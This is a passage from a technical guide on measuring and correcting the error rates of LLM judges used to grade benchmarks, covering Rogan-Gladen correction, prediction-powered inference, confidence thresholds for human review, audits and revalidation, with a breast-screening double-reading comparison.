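Nobody knows which answers are incorrect before grading them. Grading a larger share of the answers that the judge rejected turns up more incorrect ones, but it distorts both measured error rates. In the 200-answer table, suppose people graded all 40 rejected answers and a random quarter of the 160 accepted ones. They would find 24 incorrect answers that the judge had rejected and about 4 that it had accepted, for an apparent specificity of 86% instead of 60%. Counting each graded answer from the accepted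 group four times removes the distortion. A weaker model can also supply incorrect answers, but its errors may be easier for the judge to detect.

The judge may not be needed at all, which is worth checking before collecting a calibration set. If people graded 200 of the test answers and ignored the judge, the result would be 60% plus or minus 7 points, an interval half as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate from the same number of human grades, assuming unlimited test answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Just above that level, the correction helps only when the true accuracy is close to 50%. At 90% each, it helps for true accuracies between 17% and 83%.

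None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two text answers, was good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of text comparisons, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Youden's J and impossible scores

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts both kinds equally often has a J of 0. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.5 doubles any error in the raw score, and a J of 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

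Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected score. When Cai and colleagues tested image judges on 180 answers, J was 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26 for GPT-5.4, but only about 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. With J that low, a one-point error in the raw score moves the corrected score by about 18 points, so no formula can recover a useful score from Luna's verdicts.

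Some failures are easy to notice because the corrected score is impossible. It falls below 0% when the raw score is lower than the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers, and it exceeds 100% when the raw score is higher than the judge's sensitivity. For the judge in the worked example, this happens when the raw score is below 40% or above 90%.

A corrected rate can fall below zero when the calibration set has too few incorrect answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three titles that were missing from it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

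A mismatch between the calibration set and the test set can do the same. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated error rates on a full set of text comparisons and also applied them to easier subsets. Of 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. More data would not have helped, because the error rates didn't fit the subsets.

Cutting such values off at 0% or 100% hides the warning. A mismatch between the calibration set and the benchmark can also produce a plausible but wrong score. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of all correct answers but rejects 80% of wrong answers about photographs and only 40% of wrong answers about charts. A calibration set with equal numbers of wrong answers about each gives a pooled specificity of 0.60. If charts make up 80% of the benchmark and the model is 60% correct on both, the raw score is about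 75% and the corrected score is about 70%. Correcting photographs and charts separately gives 60% for each, but the calibration set then needs enough wrong answers in each group to estimate its specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for short and long responses.

Resampling is a flexible alternative to the variance formula for calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew a sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with their calibration set, and applied the correction. In an image benchmark, the resampling unit would be the image, for the reasons given earlier.

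### Comparing two models

A benchmark team can save labelling by measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every model. This works only if the error rates are the same for every model's answers. They may differ, for example if the judge favours answers from its own model family.

Suppose two models are both 60% correct and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.60 for model X and 0.40 for model Y. The raw scores are 70% for X and 78% for Y. If the team corrects both scores with X's error rates, X gets 60% and Y gets (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 76%. The correction doubles the false gap from 8 points to 16.

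With 1,000 test answers from each model and the calibration set of 160 and 40, the interval for that gap runs from about 7 to 25 points, so the result would look statistically significant. Calibrating each model separately removes the bias, but the interval for the difference is then plus or minus about 28 points, even with 200 human grades for each model.

Fiedler derives the error in a score corrected with another model's error rates:

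error = [accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J

For model Y, this is [0.60 × 0 − 0.40 × (−0.20)] / 0.50 = 0.16, the 16 points found above. J is the value for the model that supplied the error rates.

Fiedler proposes the difference in J between two models as a warning sign. If its confidence interval excludes zero, the models should not share a correction. The formula shows that models with equal J may still need separate corrections. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards Y, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55. J is 0.50 for both models, yet the shared correction gives Y a score of 70% instead of 60%. A preference for one model's style could easily take this form. It is therefore safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well.

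#### The MMLU-Pro test

Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, using its answer key as the ground truth. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B acted as judges. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The judges saw no images, so this evidence is text-only.

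In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses a method explained below.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
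| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges scored Qwen, the weaker model, above Gemma 3, and applying the same correction to both models made the error larger. The judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but less than 3% of Qwen's. A preference for the judge's own family can't explain this, because Gemma 4 rejected Gemma 3's correct answers about as often as Mistral did. With Mistral as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. The interval for the difference clearly excluded zero, so the warning sign was present in this case.

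It worked less well in other subjects. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 9 points with Mistral as judge and 6 with Gemma 4. In engineering, Gemma 3's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction raised it to 20.8 with Mistral as judge. The interval for the difference in J again included zero, although Mistral's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 (64%) than for Qwen (80%). Comparing specificity separately would have caught this case.

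The difference between two models' scores can also be right when the scores themselves are wrong. In law, Mistral accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers, though only 33% were correct. It overestimated Qwen's score by almost the same amount, so the raw difference between the two models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. The errors were similar by luck, and Mistral's error on a third model might be different.

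Even when a judge agrees closely with people, comparing systems on its uncorrected scores can mislead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with various biases and tested how often they produced a significant difference between two systems of equal quality. This should happen 5% of the time. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the rate fell as agreement with people (kappa) rose, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

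In another of Arawjo's simulations, a writing tool improved by 1.5 points out of 25 while its texts became shorter. The judge gave longer texts higher scores, so its scores showed no improvement, even though their intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.83.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human grades only to learn the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy. People grade a random sample of the answers under test, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

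accuracy = judge's score on the other answers − (judge's score on the sample − people's score on the sample)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 answers and people grade a random 200 of them. They accept 60% of the sample and the judge accepts 70%, so its score is 10 points too high. If the judge also accepts 70% of the other 1,000, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

A refinement, PPI++, adds a weight w that controls how much the judge contributes:

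accuracy = people's score on the sample + w × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the sample)

With w at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with w at 0 it uses only the human grades. PPI++ sets w to the value that gives the smallest variance, which is 0.48 in this example. The table compares the methods for the same judge and the same 200 human grades. The variance formulas come from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), except the one for the human grades alone, which is the usual formula.

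| Method | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.1 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±7.0 points |
| People's 200 grades alone | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, when the human-graded answers are a random sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ does at least as well as PPI in large samples. A poor judge harms the PPI++ estimate much less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, because PPI++ shrinks the weight on the judge's scores towards zero, while Rogan-Gladen divides by a small J.

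They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each method could use human votes for only 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

But an ordinary interval from those 41 to 49 human votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide. J was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges, and verdicts that weak added nothing useful to such a small sample. PPI++ avoided the harm the other corrections did, but it didn't save any human work.

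#### What the judge is worth in human grades

Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that would be equally informative without the judge:

effective grades = human grades / [1 − r² × (1 − human grades / all answers)]

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example r² is 0.29, so the 200 human grades combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 200 / (1 − 0.29 × 0.83), or about 263, human grades alone. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts add as much information as about 63 more human grades. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, where the effective number of human grades is about 1.5 times the actual number, and abandoning the judge below 0.2.

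Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. This limit matters for benchmarks of the strongest models. In their experiments, the savings were smaller still. A judge with reliable reference answers can avoid this limit, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than answering the question.

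#### When the sample is not random

PPI requires people to grade a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose the evaluator instead reuses the 200-answer table, which came from a model with 80% accuracy. The judge and the panel each accepted 80% of its answers, so the judge's average error is zero. PPI would therefore leave the new model's raw score at 70%, while Rogan-Gladen would correctly give 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

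Fiedler's results show that this condition often fails when the model changes. PPI++ can't avoid the problem by sharing human grades between models. Fiedler proves that its weight must then equal 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction. Even with separate grades, PPI++ overestimated Gemma 3's lead in the biology test by about 10 points, though it got the direction right. Because the judges were so weak, it relied mainly on the calibration questions, where Gemma 3's lead was probably larger by chance.

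The choice therefore depends mostly on which answers people can grade. If they can grade a random sample from each model under test, PPI++ is the better method. If they have graded only an older model's answers, Rogan-Gladen is the better starting point, but people should grade some of the new model's answers to check that the judge's error rates still hold.

Several practical rules protect the random sample:

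- Finish tuning the judge's prompt on other answers. If someone adjusts the prompt after seeing its mistakes on the sample, the judge will look better there than on the rest.
- Choose the sample before looking at the verdicts. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most PPI methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people grade.
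- When comparing models on the same questions, have people grade the same questions for every model.
- Grade at least 30 answers per model, as Arawjo advises. This is a minimum for the method to work, and a precise score needs far more.

If the judge and people agree on all 30 answers in a small sample, PPI treats the judge as faultless, although its true error rate could be nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the sample, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing that they were added.

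PPI also works for average marks on a scale. If the judge gives each answer one point too many, the correction subtracts one point. To estimate how many answers deserve each mark, Lee and colleagues extend Rogan-Gladen to a table showing, for each mark people give, how often the judge gives each possible mark. A five-point scale needs 25 such rates, so rare marks may have to be combined.

### What to report

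Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Papers that use an automated judge should report the following alongside the agreement figures recommended earlier:

- the raw score, the corrected score and the name of the correction
- which models wrote the answers that people graded
- whether anyone used those answers to tune the judge
- the judge's error rates and J separately for each model
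- for comparisons, whether the models shared a calibration set, and how far each error rate differed between them
- a confidence interval for the corrected score that allows for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set
- the score from the human grades alone, if they are a random sample, so that readers can see what the judge added
- any corrected score that fell below 0% or above 100%, before rounding it to the limit
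- how much the results change with the judge's prompt, settings or model, since Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that such changes can reverse rankings and that ordinary confidence intervals leave them out

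## Deciding which verdicts a person should check

A corrected score can be accurate even when hundreds of the verdicts behind it are wrong. That is enough for a benchmark result, but not for someone who acts on individual verdicts, for example to delete wrong answers from a training set. People then have to check some of the verdicts, and it is hard to find the wrong ones without regrading every answer.

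### Running the judge again

The easiest check is to repeat the same request and see whether the verdict changes. The table gives more detail on the two small judges that scored 300 text answers from 0 to 100 in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026).

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
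| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The mean correlation between pairs of people was 0.97, so disagreement among people can't explain the judges' low agreement with them. LLaMA was the more consistent judge but the less accurate, and its correlation with people on mathematics was only 0.03.

Running a judge several times on the same answer reveals only the errors that come from randomness in how the model generates text. A judge that misreads a chart the same way on every run will give the same wrong verdict each time.

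Newer judges show the same gap. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models compare 4,000 pairs of text answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders, then repeated this twice on 500 of the pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict in all three runs | Same verdict in both orders | Kappa with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 86% | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 83% | 0.27 |
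| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 88% | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 89% | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 81% | 79% | 0.05 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, so their repeatability is little evidence of how well they judge. The kappas are low partly because the reference for each pair was one user's vote, which is noisy. Even so, a rule that sends a person only the verdicts that change when the judge is rerun would have sent none of Flash-Lite's.

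### Which warning signs work

A warning sign is useful if it appears more often on wrong verdicts than on right ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, calculated this for four open judges from 2024 on three sets of text comparisons. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, earlier tested some of the same warning signs with GPT-4-turbo on two sets.

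| Source of the confidence | Four open judges | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The judge states a number | 0.45–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probability the model assigns to its verdict | 0.66–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Whether the verdict survives a swap of the answers | 0.66–0.77 | Not tested |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.69–0.82 | Not tested |
| Simulated annotators | 0.59–0.69 (two judges) | 0.72–0.76 |

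The judges' stated confidence was useless or nearly useless. Stated confidence can also mislead when a judge works from images. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared web agents on 25 tasks. When it saw only animated screen recordings, without the written record of what each agent did, its agreement with people fell to 48% while its stated confidence rose.

Token probabilities work better, but they can overstate how reliable a verdict is. In Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one score for 83% of image-grounded answers, yet it matched the human score on only 32%. Inflated probabilities can still help separate more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones if the cut-off is set using labelled data. However, some providers don't reveal them.

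Simulated annotators are repeated runs of one judge, each prompted with example verdicts from a different person. This method worked best of those Jung and colleagues tried, but in *SCOPE* it did worse than the plain probability in all six comparisons. A team should therefore test the signals on its own calibration set before choosing one.

Swapping the order of the answers reveals much more instability than repeating the request. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after an identical repeat. But a verdict that stays the same after a swap may still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that the stable verdicts of four text judges matched the reference 60 to 69% of the time, compared with 47 to 51% for the unstable ones. Sending the unstable verdicts to people would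 remove those near chance but leave an error rate of at least 31% among the rest.

Whether a person should check those close calls depends on what the verdicts are for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judges are most inconsistent on pairs of answers similar in quality, and that these pairs matter least for ranking models. Someone who needs each verdict to be right still needs to check them.

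Disagreement between judges is the signal that takes the most work to use, and it misses errors that the judges share. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but 9% of those shared verdicts were wrong. Sending the other 681 items to people would still have left about 29 errors undetected.

A second judge helps more with detecting a bad judge than with confirming that a good one is right. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right winner in 22, and both got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

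### Setting the threshold on labelled data

Jung and colleagues turn a confidence signal into a rule with a statistical guarantee:

1. Choose the lowest acceptable agreement with people, such as 90%, and the acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Have people grade a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face. Most of the experiments used 500.
3. Run the judge on the sample and record its verdicts and confidence.
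4. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Among the verdicts above it, count the disagreements with people and calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate.
5. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that limit exceeds 10%.
6. On new cases, keep the verdicts above the threshold and send the rest to people.

The table shows an invented example with 500 labelled cases. The upper limits use the exact binomial formula at 90% confidence.

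| Threshold | Verdicts kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The threshold stays at 0.90 because the true rate at 0.80 could be above 10%, even though the observed rate looks acceptable. The judge's verdict then stands for about 40% of new answers, and people grade the other 60%. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed rate alone, the judge missed the target in about half of 1,000 random splits of the data.

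At least 90% of calibration samples drawn this way are guaranteed to give a threshold at which the kept verdicts meet the target. The share of verdicts left to people depends on how strict the target is. These results come from a cascade in which Mistral-7B judged first and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo.

| Material | Target agreement | Judges keep | Left to people |
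|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| Chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Chat answers | 80% | 79.1% | 20.9% |

The share of verdicts a judge can keep also depends on the material. With a 10% error limit in *SCOPE*, Qwen2.5-7B could keep 59% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 25% on another.

These tests all used pairwise comparisons, but the same calculation works for correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied it to answers to factual questions. When a verdict was too uncertain, their judge searched the web and graded the answer again, leaving the case for a person only if the new verdict was still too uncertain. For an image-grounded answer, the judge might instead enlarge part of the image and grade again, though that would need its own test.

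The guarantee covers average agreement with people across all kept verdicts, so a judge that accepts every answer can still meet it if enough answers are correct. Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections reduce this risk because the judge then has to meet the target on each kind of verdict. The target for acceptances also has to be well above the share of correct answers.

The cases that automated judges leave to people are harder for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human grades per case and found that an average of 81.5% of graders chose the majority verdict on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the judges decided themselves. One reviewer per case may therefore not be enough, and the most important cases may need a panel with a way to settle disagreements.

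### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have long used a similar system to decide which cases need more attention. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a meeting resolves their disagreements. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reading raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 screenings from 616 to 698, but it also led to 612 more women being called back for tests.

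BreastScreen Norway has two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5. A score of 2 or more from either one sends the case to a consensus meeting. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers the screenings of 487,118 women. For 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that screening detected, one of the two radiologists had scored the breast as normal.

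Two smaller British audits describe what happened to disagreements. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, covers a service in the English Midlands, and Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, cover a unit in Northern Ireland.

| Programme | Disagreements | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
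| Norway, 2006–2017 | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 |
| English Midlands, two screening rounds | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 |
| Northern Ireland, 2021–2022 | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 |

Arbitration spared most of these women further tests. But it can't correct a mistake that both readers make, because a mammogram that both call normal never reaches the arbiter. In Norway, doctors diagnosed cancer in another 911 women within two years of screening, after a negative result or a false alarm. Both radiologists had scored 735 of those mammograms (81%) as normal. Most were probably not reading errors, since Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20 to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier images. At that rate, both readers would still have overlooked roughly 150 to 180 cancers. Arbiters make mistakes too, since the consensus meeting had dismissed a further 117.

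An equivalent system for grading would use two judges from unrelated model families, and a person would settle their disagreements. That person would have a heavier workload than in Norway, where the radiologists disagreed on 7% of mammograms. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different judge models disagreed on about 24% of verdicts. The two judges would probably also share more errors than the radiologists did, since even judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

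Neither judge should see the other's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers copy the first reader's decision to call a woman back when they can see it, so the case skips arbitration.

Some benchmarks recheck only one kind of verdict. In *DSV-Mem* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember text and images, GPT-5.5 grades the answers, and those it marks incorrect get a second judgment. This can restore credit for a correct answer, but wrong answers that GPT-5.5 accepted are never rechecked, so the procedure can only raise the reported score.

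### Auditing the verdicts nobody questioned

People can find errors that trigger no warning sign only by checking a random sample of the verdicts they would otherwise never see. Wrongly accepted answers are the main concern, because most of the judges described earlier accept too many answers.

Suppose people audit 60 accepted verdicts and find no mistakes. If 5% of all accepted verdicts were wrong, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An error rate of about 5% is still possible, which would mean 40 wrong answers in a benchmark with 800 accepted ones. The exact 95% upper limit on the error rate comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of verdicts audited, and 3/n is a good approximation.

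| Verdicts audited, no errors found | Upper limit for the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. If several audited answers concern the same image, the real limit is higher, so drawing one answer per image is best.

A judge can have a low error rate among the answers it accepts and still miss many of the wrong ones. In the earlier worked table with 190 correct answers out of 200, the judge accepted 175 answers. Only four of those (2.3%) were wrong, but they were 40% of all the wrong answers. In a large set with the same rates, an audit of 60 accepted answers would find no wrong answers about a quarter of the time. An audit limits how many wrong answers get through, but it can't replace an estimate of specificity.

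*DiffSpot* (2026), which tests whether models can spot small differences between two screenshots, includes an audit of this kind. Three reviewers checked the verdicts of the judge, gpt-oss-120b, against the screenshots, the model's answer and the true difference. All three agreed that the judge was wrong in 1% of cases, and they split on about 14%. The paper treats the 1% as a tight bound on the judge's errors, which is too optimistic because some of the split cases may also be errors. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before deciding, whereas auditors should work blind, like the graders of a calibration set.

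### When to validate again

Error rates and thresholds apply to the conditions in which they were measured. Four kinds of change call for a new validation, and some need more new human work than others.

| What has changed | Are the old human grades still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, version or settings | Yes | Run the new judge on the calibration set and recalculate its error rates and threshold |
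| Judge's prompt | Yes, if nobody used them to write the prompt | The same |
| Type of image or question | No | Have people grade a new sample |
| Models being graded | Only as a comparison | Have people grade a sample of each new model's answers |

A newer or larger judge may agree with people less than the one it replaces. In tests by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking of nine systems had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking, compared with 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The human votes measure preference, not correctness, so Opus may have been right more often than these figures suggest. Switching judges would still have changed the published ranking.

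Small changes to the prompt can affect a judge's results more with images than with text. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much judges' results varied with prompt wording. For Gemini 2.5, the variation was between 0.03 and 0.29 on text tasks and above 1.0 on every image task.

The type of image affects how far a score can be trusted. Kumar and colleagues calculated how wide a range around LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores must be to contain the human score 90% of the time. The range was 2.1 points for questions about the aesthetics of photographs and 3.5 for infographics, out of a maximum of 4 on a five-point scale. A threshold for human review set on photographs could therefore let through far too many errors on infographics.

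The evidence is mixed on whether thresholds carry over to new graded models. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chat models and applied them to another, the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. But both groups came from the same collection, so a new generation of models would be a harder test. An overall guarantee can also hold while the judge favours one model over another, as it did in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

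Some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a hosted model under the same name. Rerunning the judge every month on a fixed set of old answers would reveal most of these changes without new human grades. It won't reveal gradual changes in the images or the answers, so the random audit has to continue as long as the judge is in use.
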